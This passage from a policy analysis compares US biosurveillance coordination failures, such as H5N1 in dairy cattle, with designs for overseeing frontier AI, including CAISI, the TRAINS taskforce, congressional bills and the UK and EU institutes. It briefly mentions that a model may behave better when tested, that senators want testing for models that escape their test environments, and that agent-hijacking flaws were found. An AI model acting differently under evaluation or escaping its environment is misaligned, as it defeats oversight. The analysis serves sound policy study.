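- Another worried that a department with police and security duties would pass health data to people who did not understand them.

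Some of these reasons look like turf protection, and GAO had found in 2009 that several agencies did not trust the center. But the CDC also depended on data from states, which might have sent less if it had broken its agreements. That would have left everyone worse off.

The law was also weak. Member agencies had only to use their "best efforts" to share data, and the law didn't name any agency that had to join. Some useful data didn't exist. For instance, water suppliers reported violations of drinking water standards only every three months, and there was little information about disease in wild animals.

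Without raw data, the center had to rely on news reports and documents the agencies had already published. Eight of the 11 agencies with major surveillance duties said the center's work did little or nothing to help them identify outbreaks. They already had the information or could get it faster from each other. This gave them even less reason to send data or staff, so the center couldn't improve.

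Agencies with smaller roles found the center more useful. Five of eight said it gave them moderate help in identifying outbreaks, because they had no time to read everyone else's reports. A center like this can therefore be useful as a news service even when it fails at its main task. But the agencies wanted new analysis, and one official complained that the center did not "connect the dots".

GAO considered abolishing the center and giving its task to another agency, but HSToday notes that that agency might have faced the same obstacles. The CDC, for example, has far more expertise, but its agreements with the states would still restrict it, and the agriculture department might still worry about trade.

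The center partly solved this problem through a partnership with Veterans Affairs that began in 2015. Since 2017, its authorised analysts have been able to use medical data that don't identify patients. By the time of GAO's *Biodefense* (2023), the center's software was collecting about 15,000 articles a day, and officials at 11 of 12 agencies said they used its reports. But the CDC still couldn't share its raw data, and said that renegotiating every agreement with the states would be impractical. The center had about $16 million a year, six federal employees and about 30 contractors.

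Its future is now unclear. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that Congress closed the Homeland Security office that housed it and spread the office's work across the department. He thinks some of the moves make sense, such as giving radiation detectors to the border agency that uses them. But he expects the work to lose influence because a coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary.

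### H5N1 influenza in dairy cattle

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it worldwide since 2003. Scientists at the agriculture department later estimated, by comparing virus genomes, that it passed from a wild bird to American cattle in late 2023. By February 2024, dairy farmers in Texas were seeing cows that ate little and gave thick, yellowish milk.

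No federal agency was routinely testing cows for influenza, because almost nobody expected cows to catch it. A private veterinarian sent samples from sick cows and dead farm cats to a laboratory at Iowa State University, which found the virus. The agriculture department confirmed the finding on 25 March, probably three or four months after the cattle became infected. A week later, health officials announced that a Texas dairy worker had also caught the virus.

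Each agency now had some power to find out how far the virus had spread, but none could examine the cows, the milk and the workers by itself.

| Body | What it could require | What it could not require |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture department | Tests before cattle crossed state lines; reports of positive results; later, samples of raw milk | Tests of farm workers |
| FDA | Safety standards for milk sold across state lines | Tests of live cows on farms |
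| CDC | Very little on a farm; it could advise, supply tests and send experts when a state invited them | Entry to farms or tests of workers |
| State governments | Tests and quarantine on farms in their own state | Anything in another state |

The agriculture department's first national order, issued on 24 April, required farmers to test lactating dairy cows before moving them to another state, and required laboratories to report any infected cattle. Farmers who kept their cows in the same state didn't have to test them, and had reason not to, since a positive result could restrict the farm's business.

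The next day the FDA reported that about one in five samples of milk from shops contained traces of the virus. Pasteurisation had killed it, so the milk was safe. But officials then knew of only about three dozen infected herds, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's result unless many infections had gone unnoticed. If 1 per cent of the country's roughly 26,000 dairy farms were infected, or 260 farms, and each carton mixed milk from 20 randomly chosen farms, about 18 per cent of cartons would test positive. Milk doesn't mix randomly, so 260 isn't an estimate of the real number, but the calculation shows how much a second agency could learn by testing something different, in this case milk it could buy without any farmer's permission.

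Even so, national testing did not begin for more than seven months. The agriculture department offered farmers money and voluntary testing, and Colorado ordered its dairy farms to test their milk every week from July. On 6 December 2024 the department ordered milk companies and farms across the country to provide samples of raw milk when asked. By then it had confirmed the virus in about 700 herds in 15 states, and nearly 60 people had tested positive.

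Divided jurisdiction caused some of this delay. The CDC wanted to know how many workers were infected, but had to rely on states and farmers who were not always eager to help. But the delay in ordering milk tests was the agriculture department's own decision, because it already had the power to order them. The department issued both its April and December orders under the Animal Health Protection Act of 2002, which lets it take measures to detect livestock diseases.

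The department may have had good reasons to wait. Farmers who resented compulsory tests could have hidden sick cows, and laboratories needed time to prepare. But the department also promotes American farm products, so it had a motive to avoid finding more infected milk. The public record doesn't show how much this mattered. A food safety agency with no duty to promote milk might have acted sooner, or it might have lacked the farmers' trust and the network of veterinary laboratories that the department had.

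### The case for one leader

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group of former officials and legislators, has argued since 2015 that someone must be in charge of all biodefense work. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, was one of its founding chairmen. Its original report proposed giving the job to the vice president, who could speak for the president, settle disputes between cabinet secretaries and influence their budgets. An agency head in that role would have to direct officials of equal rank.

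GAO had found a similar problem in 2010. By its later account, the United States had no national strategy for disease surveillance and no "designated focal point" with enough authority and resources. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (September 2026) recommends giving the job to the national security adviser and endorses the commission's broader 2024 plan.

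A leader could have helped in some of the cases above. He could have asked in April 2024 why farmers were testing only the cows they moved, and pressed the agriculture department to use its powers. He could also have chosen a body to assess the risk from all laboratories together, as GAO wanted. But an order from Washington couldn't have changed the CDC's agreements with the states, and he would probably never have heard about the garden hose in Reedley.

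Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that agencies build expertise through their ordinary work. Veterinarians know what a healthy cow looks like, and CDC scientists know which laboratory results are unusual. Moving these experts into one biodefense agency could cut them off from the colleagues and daily practice that maintain their skills. It could also put a security agency in charge of health data that patients and farmers provided for other purposes.

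The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the commission's proposal doesn't require a White House leader to move the scientists. It is harder to know whether he would have enough staff to understand what they told him. The Atlantic Council article notes that as many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security by the end of the Biden administration, but that at times under Trump nobody has worked on it exclusively. The administration had moved pandemic planning into the National Security Council, which already handled other biodefense work. The article accepts the logic of this move but criticises the accompanying cuts.

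The separate pandemic office shrank from 15 employees in 2024 to two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reports that summer departures left the White House without a senior official for pandemics, biosecurity or biodefense. More recently, the administration has begun to revive this work because it fears AI could help someone carry out a biological attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

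### How far the comparison with AI goes

The center's trouble with data is probably the closest parallel. CAISI, like the CDC, gets much of its information from outsiders on agreed terms. If a company lets CAISI test an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, CAISI may be unable to give the full results to an office that combines evidence from several agencies. Ordering CAISI to share would not fix this if the company then withdrew its cooperation. Writing permission to share into the first agreement would be better, since the CDC found it impractical to renegotiate later. The Veterans Affairs partnership suggests that CAISI could instead share a summary that describes the danger without revealing the company's secrets.

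The government's hacking benchmark, like the select agent list, misses any danger that officials left out. Outsiders also matter in both fields. Hugging Face noticed an AI agent in its own systems before any government office did, much as the laboratory in Maryland noticed live anthrax in its own sample.

The Select Agent Program can require a laboratory to register, inspect it unannounced and stop its work. The agriculture department could require samples of raw milk once it decided to. No federal agency has comparable powers over a frontier model. When officials miss a danger in biosecurity, it is often reasonable to ask why they didn't use their authority. Officials who miss a danger from AI may have had no authority to use, and a new coordinator wouldn't give them any.

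In another respect, AI should be easier to monitor than disease. A new disease could appear at any of thousands of American hospitals or about 26,000 dairy farms, but only a handful of American companies make frontier models. An office seeking early warnings could talk to every one of those companies each week with far fewer people than the 36 who worked at the biosurveillance center in 2023. Open models are harder to follow once people have downloaded them, and if powerful models become cheap to build, a small company could develop one unnoticed, much as the Reedley laboratory operated unnoticed.

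Evidence about AI models also differs from evidence about disease. Two laboratories that test the same milk can usually expect the same result, and a virus doesn't change its behavior because it is being tested, whereas a model may behave better. But a company can give two agencies identical copies of a model, and either agency can repeat a test months later. Investigators of the cattle outbreak could not go back and test the first infected cow, so they had to estimate when she fell ill from later generations of the virus.

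The biggest difference between laboratories and AI is how fast they change. Inspectors can visit a laboratory twice in three years because its freezers and procedures change slowly, and the pathogen policy could arrive almost a year late without becoming obsolete. METR, which tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks these models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow more than fivefold in the roughly nine months between H5N1's confirmation in cattle and the start of national milk testing.

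## Coordinating agencies or merging them

Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies that share a task usually isn't the solution to fragmentation, and that governments would do better to make the separate agencies work together.

Congress rarely merges agencies, because committees, interest groups and the agencies themselves defend the existing arrangement. After the 2008 financial crisis, some people proposed combining the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, with the commission that regulates futures, but Congress kept both. The Homeland Security merger seemed possible only because of the sense of emergency after September 11.

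Presidents can't reorganise the government on a large scale without Congress. This is less of an obstacle for AI than for most subjects, because Trump assigned many of the agencies' AI tasks himself and could reassign them the same way. But moving an office wouldn't create a new legal power over AI companies.

A merger also leaves some jurisdictional boundaries in place. After the Department of Homeland Security absorbed its agencies, GAO found that the division of drug investigations among agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, which Congress had left in the Justice Department, could still lead to duplicated work and endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi expect that merging the financial regulators would turn disputes between agencies into disputes within one. That could still be an improvement, since the head of an agency can settle an internal dispute, while only the president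 can settle one between departments.

### What the coordination tools cost

The simplest tool is a duty to consult, which can be weak or strong. The examples in the table come from Freeman and Rossi, and the last column shows how each duty could apply to frontier AI.

| Duty | Existing example | Equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| May consult | The EPA may consult any federal agency about registering a pesticide | CAISI may ask Energy's scientists about an odd biology score |
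| Must consult | Agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that could harm protected species | The NSA's director must consult several officials before he designates a model |
| Must reply in public | The EPA must publish timely comments from two other departments on its pesticide rules, with its own response | The NSA would have to answer CAISI's objections in writing |
| Must follow advice unless the law forbids it | The commission that licenses dams must accept other agencies' recommendations unless they conflict with its legal duties | Commerce would have to act on a CAISI warning or publish a legal reason for refusing |
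| Must get agreement | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement for rules on coal mining waste | A company could release a model only if CAISI and the NSA both approved |

Consultation takes staff time, and stronger duties to consult can also require long negotiations. An agency with a weak duty can treat it as a formality or ask for advice too late. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the agency that approved offshore drilling had apparently made its decisions by the time government ocean scientists raised environmental concerns. AI agencies have even less time to consult. Other departments get 30 days to comment on a pesticide rule, but the government has access to a new AI model for 30 days in total. Freeman and Rossi recommend joint teams from the start, which may be the only kind of consultation fast enough for AI.

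Agencies can also sign an agreement, usually called a memorandum of understanding. These agreements are inexpensive, flexible and often under ten pages long. A 2005 agreement lets the federal energy regulator request confidential trading data from the futures regulator and specifies who else may see it. CAISI could use a similar agreement to pass a company's test results to the Energy Department's biologists, provided the company had consented.

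Courts generally can't enforce agreements between agencies, and an unhappy agency can block one by refusing to cooperate. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and applicants went on seeking approval from one agency after another. The agencies had to negotiate a new agreement in 2009 that put different agencies in the lead and set clear deadlines.

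The number of agreements can also be a problem. If each of the eight main bodies in American AI oversight signed an agreement with every other, they would need 28. If one of the eight served as a central office and the others signed agreements only with it, they would need seven, but the arrangement would then depend on that office.

Joint rules bind agencies more tightly. In 2009 carmakers faced fuel economy standards from the highway safety agency, greenhouse gas standards from the EPA, and separate greenhouse gas standards from California. President Obama had the two federal agencies write their standards together. Their staff often met daily and formed joint technical teams. The highway agency improved its computer model with the EPA's research, but each agency kept its own model. California agreed to accept compliance with the federal standards.

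Joint rulemaking took a great deal of work, and joint rules made up only 3.9 per cent of federal rules in 2010. Agencies can't yet use it for frontier AI because no federal agency has clear authority to write binding safety rules for the models. The closest equivalent is the hacking benchmark that Treasury, the NSA and CISA must build together.

Coordination can also make dangers harder to detect. The car agencies adopted common inputs to reduce the differences between their results. That helps a company that needs one standard, but two AI testers who use the same inputs may miss the same danger. Agencies could reduce this risk by finishing their own tests before they compare results.

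Freeman and Rossi say that companies find it harder to play agencies off against each other when the agencies take a joint position. They cite reports that large banks weakened a stricter regulator by appealing to Treasury and the Federal Reserve. An AI company that disliked CAISI's findings might similarly appeal to a friendlier department.

### White House coordination and Biber's reply

Freeman and Rossi think that when agencies don't want to cooperate, someone above the agencies has to make them. The president can order joint work with a deadline, appoint an adviser, create a council, or have the White House budget office review each agency's rules. Freeman had worked on several of the article's examples in the Obama White House, so she knew how they happened but also had some reason to view them favorably.

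White House coordination uses up the attention of people who have little to spare. It can also come too late, since officials who have worked on a decision for months resist changing it. A special adviser, such as an AI czar, usually has no legal power over departments.

A coordinator can also leave out an important agency. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, had no visible role in Trump's "super intelligence" task force in October 2026. CISA was still missing in November. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. The task force might also be slow to hear about any AI-assisted attacks the operators noticed.

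Freeman and Rossi argue convincingly that coordination can work, but they rely mostly on individual examples and have few figures on what it costs. They recommend that the government start tracking those costs and that agencies write down how they will coordinate. In one GAO review, seven of nine financial regulators had not done so.

In *The More the Merrier*, a short reply, Biber welcomes their article but points out that its main examples involve agencies with a common goal. Some agencies are rivals, and some can veto each other's decisions. These relationships affect whom a company has to influence. If three agencies must all agree before the government delays a model, a company that wants to avoid a delay needs to win over only one of them, but if any of the three can order a delay, it must win over all of them.

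Biber also thinks scholars have paid too much attention to outside pressures on agencies, such as Congress and the courts, and too little to the people inside them. An agency's engineers, lawyers or scientists may welcome a new subject or resist it. A White House official needs to know which agencies will cooperate after a single instruction and which will need continued monitoring. Biber doesn't claim to know how to tell the two kinds apart, and calls for much more empirical research. The same questions apply to AI oversight. NSA staff may be glad to share hacking tests with CAISI but reluctant to explain an intelligence report to it, and an order to "coordinate" would not distinguish between the two tasks.

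### The TRAINS taskforce

US agencies have already tried coordinating through a taskforce. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

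The members were to lend experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. The work was to include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and military uses of AI. In principle, this arrangement is well suited to the pathogen example. CAISI could share the biology score, an Energy Department laboratory could judge it, and the NSA might know of a group that wanted such help.

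Outsiders can't tell how often this has happened. Much of the work would be classified or covered by agreements with companies, so the lack of published results doesn't show that the taskforce has achieved little. But CAISI could safely publish how many members have lent staff, how often the taskforce meets and how many models its members have tested jointly. Similar figures were enough to show that the National Biosurveillance Integration Center was in trouble.

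The taskforce can't require companies to provide models, require members to share what they know, or delay a release. It also depends on CAISI, which chairs it, to bring the members together. In the summer of 2026, officials told CAISI to stop meeting other agencies. The ban seems to have been partial, but it still shows the risk of relying on one central office without legal protection.

### The designs on offer

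Politicians and companies have proposed several other arrangements. Few of the texts fit neatly into one design, and some would combine two.

#### One agency with power over all catastrophic risks

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Developers who released a model without taking part in the testing would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Those who took part would not be fined if their models did badly, so the bill goes only part of the way toward creating an agency that can stop a dangerous model.

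Anthropic's public framework of June 2026 goes further and would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. But in October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web's report on the leak, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the bill's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

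According to Transformer, some lawmakers in House Science Committee discussions have also considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. They worried that Commerce's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety testing. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving CAISI there would bring its testers closer to the department's weapons scientists, but wouldn't by itself give the testers any power over a model's release. It would also have the transition costs of any reorganisation.

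#### Specialised agencies under a lead

This is closest to what the United States already has, with Clayton's task force coordinating departments that keep their own powers.

Some members of Congress also want many agencies involved. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act. It would write existing AI programmes into law and take an "all-hands-on-deck approach", according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that they wanted federal agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for models that escape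 their test environments. Stronger duties like these would help most if each were also assigned to a specific agency.

#### One technical centre that serves the others

OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI become the government's main evaluator. Developers would have to submit their most capable models before release, but CAISI couldn't block them, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. She also doubts that the government can easily use its classified intelligence and weapons expertise in tests. These are real advantages, but they require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.

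The AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's narrower bill, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but Transformer reports that a House rule on spending stopped their amendments. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave its parent body, NIST, and have more authority. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and perhaps help it recruit, but other departments could still ignore its findings.

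The Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and CAISI would license and supervise private organisations that audit models. A developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Khan, who examined a similar proposal in OpenAI's plan, thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies.

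Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Khan warns that if any such law overrides the states before the federal tests are ready, the government will lose the reports that California already requires and get nothing in return for some time.

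#### An industry-funded body

Brokerage firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry funds and the SEC oversees. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar AI regulator, which would also report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump hadn't yet seen it.

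Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a related proposal the same week. A board of independent experts would review models and work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as hacking and biological threats. The companies would pay for the board's staff and computing power. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

An industry-funded body could pay salaries that CAISI can't, and it wouldn't have to wait for Congress to fund it. One worry is that the companies would be paying for the office that can delay their products. Fixed fees that the companies couldn't reduce would help. The SEC is also an odd choice of supervisor because it protects investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time. The plan didn't specify what the tests would cover or what the SEC would do.

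#### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The only one of these designs in force in early December was the existing, loose version of a lead agency. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Transformer reported that most Democrats found the draft's limits on state laws too broad, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

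Its sponsors then tried to pass it in pieces. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill on CAISI in late June. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), the act would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size.

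House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no sign that any has become law since. There is also no public sign that Trump has adopted the FINRA plan, although Clayton, who leads the task force, is a former SEC chairman.

### Britain's testing institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the best available example of a technical centre that serves other agencies. It has no regulatory power, and it tests American companies' models by agreement, much as CAISI does. Yet the developers credit the UK institute with several findings, and CAISI with none, in their reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6.

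The institutes' formal structures are too similar to explain much of this difference. Each sits inside a larger department and relies on companies to give it access. The two have also agreed to share research and testing.

Resources are a better explanation. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News reported a larger gap, but seems to have left out a temporary federal loan to CAISI. A bigger team can attack a model's safeguards for longer and in more ways, so it should find more weaknesses.

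The British institute is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. It works with the government's cybersecurity centre and feeds its findings into regulation. CAISI, by contrast, lost two directors in four months, and its staff had little influence over the decision on Fable.

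CAISI's history suggests that money isn't the whole explanation. In September 2025, when CAISI was already a small office in the same department, OpenAI reported that it had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. The turmoil of 2026 may have made CAISI less effective, CAISI may have had less time with the newer models, or the companies may not have mentioned what it found. Two reports, one on Mythos and Fable and one on GPT-5.6, are too few to decide between these explanations.

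Resources most plausibly explain much of the difference in testing, and political standing explains the difference in influence. A larger budget for CAISI would therefore probably produce more findings, but wouldn't ensure that anyone used them. Congress could check this by comparing, before and after a budget increase, how many planted dangers CAISI caught and how long each warning took to reach the Commerce Secretary.

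### The EU's division between models and uses

The European Union has divided AI oversight by law instead of by presidential order. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office can also supervise that system.

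The Commission has much stronger powers than CAISI. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its developer and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a danger, whereas a biologist at CAISI has no recognised way to raise an alarm.

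Dividing oversight between models and their uses could still cause problems. Suppose a hospital in Spain finds that a diagnostic program gives dangerous advice. The Spanish authority sees the program, but the fault may be in a model that an American company built. The EU AI Act lets national authorities ask the AI Office for help getting information about the model, but this will work only if someone in Spain suspects the model.

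Europe has centralised the testing of models, but national security, including intelligence about who might misuse them, also remains with the member states. The AI Office could find that a model was unusually good at biology while a French or Polish intelligence service knew of a group that wanted to use it.

The EU's system has little track record yet, because its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission could not start enforcing them until August 2026. The EU has a clearer structure and stronger powers than the US, but whether its AI Office detects more dangers will also depend on how many good testers it can hire.

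### One weak warning in four systems

The table compares how each design might handle the pathogen example. Suppose one agency has a slightly high biology score for a new model, and an intelligence agency has a report about a group that wants help with a pathogen. Each piece of evidence alone suggests about a 9 per cent chance of danger, but together they suggest a 50 per cent chance. The first design is assumed to be a single agency inside the Energy Department that can block a release.

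| Design | Looking | Recognising the signal | Combining the evidence | Reaching someone who can act | Where the warning would most likely be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One powerful agency | The law requires it | One team of experts decides | Fairly easy, since Energy has its own intelligence office | The tester can act | Recognising |
| Specialised agencies under a lead | Only if an agency has the duty | Specialists are available | Both agencies must send weak evidence to the lead | The lead can go to the president | Combining |
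| One technical centre | Companies must submit models, under OpenAI's plan | Good, with enough biologists | Possible through TRAINS | Another department must agree | Acting |
| Industry-funded body | Good access and plenty of money | Good, if funders don't influence the threshold | Staff may lack clearance to see the report | The body or its federal supervisor acts | Combining |

A single powerful agency needs the fewest steps to get from a test to a decision, but only one team decides whether a slightly high score matters. If that team treats the score as noise, nobody asks the intelligence office for related reports, and no other agency has tested the model. Having a small outside team repeat some of the tests would reduce this risk without undoing the merger.

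Two specialised agencies under a lead may both understand their own evidence perfectly and still have no reason to report it. A 9 per cent chance may not seem worth Clayton's time. The lead could solve this by setting a lower threshold for sharing evidence than for acting on it. If one harmless model in 20 produces such a score, an office that tests 100 models a year would pass on about five false leads, which a small staff could easily check. This would be harder for the intelligence agencies, which receive far more reports. They could instead give the lead's staff a way to search for relevant ones.

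The technical centre would probably put the evidence together if its biologists had clearances and TRAINS met regularly. It would then have to persuade another department to delay a valuable product on even odds, and CAISI's experience with Fable suggests that the warning would fail at that point. A rule like the one for dam licences would help by requiring Commerce to act on the warning or publish a legal reason for refusing.

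An industry-funded body might well be the first to notice the odd score, because it could afford the best testers. But an intelligence agency would hesitate to send a secret report to a private organisation, particularly one whose staff might later work for the companies. The body could employ a few people with clearances, or send its scores to a government office whose staff have them. The second option is easier to set up, but the office would need enough expertise to see why a slightly high score mattered.

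Anthropic's leaked bill would make it harder to stop a release, because even with both pieces of evidence, the government would have to convince a judge that the risk was catastrophic and imminent. A 50% chance that a model will help someone attack at an unknown date might not be enough. The requirement would protect companies from another shutdown based on unpublished evidence, like Fable's. But officials who had noticed a danger, understood it and combined the evidence correctly could still be unable to stop the release.
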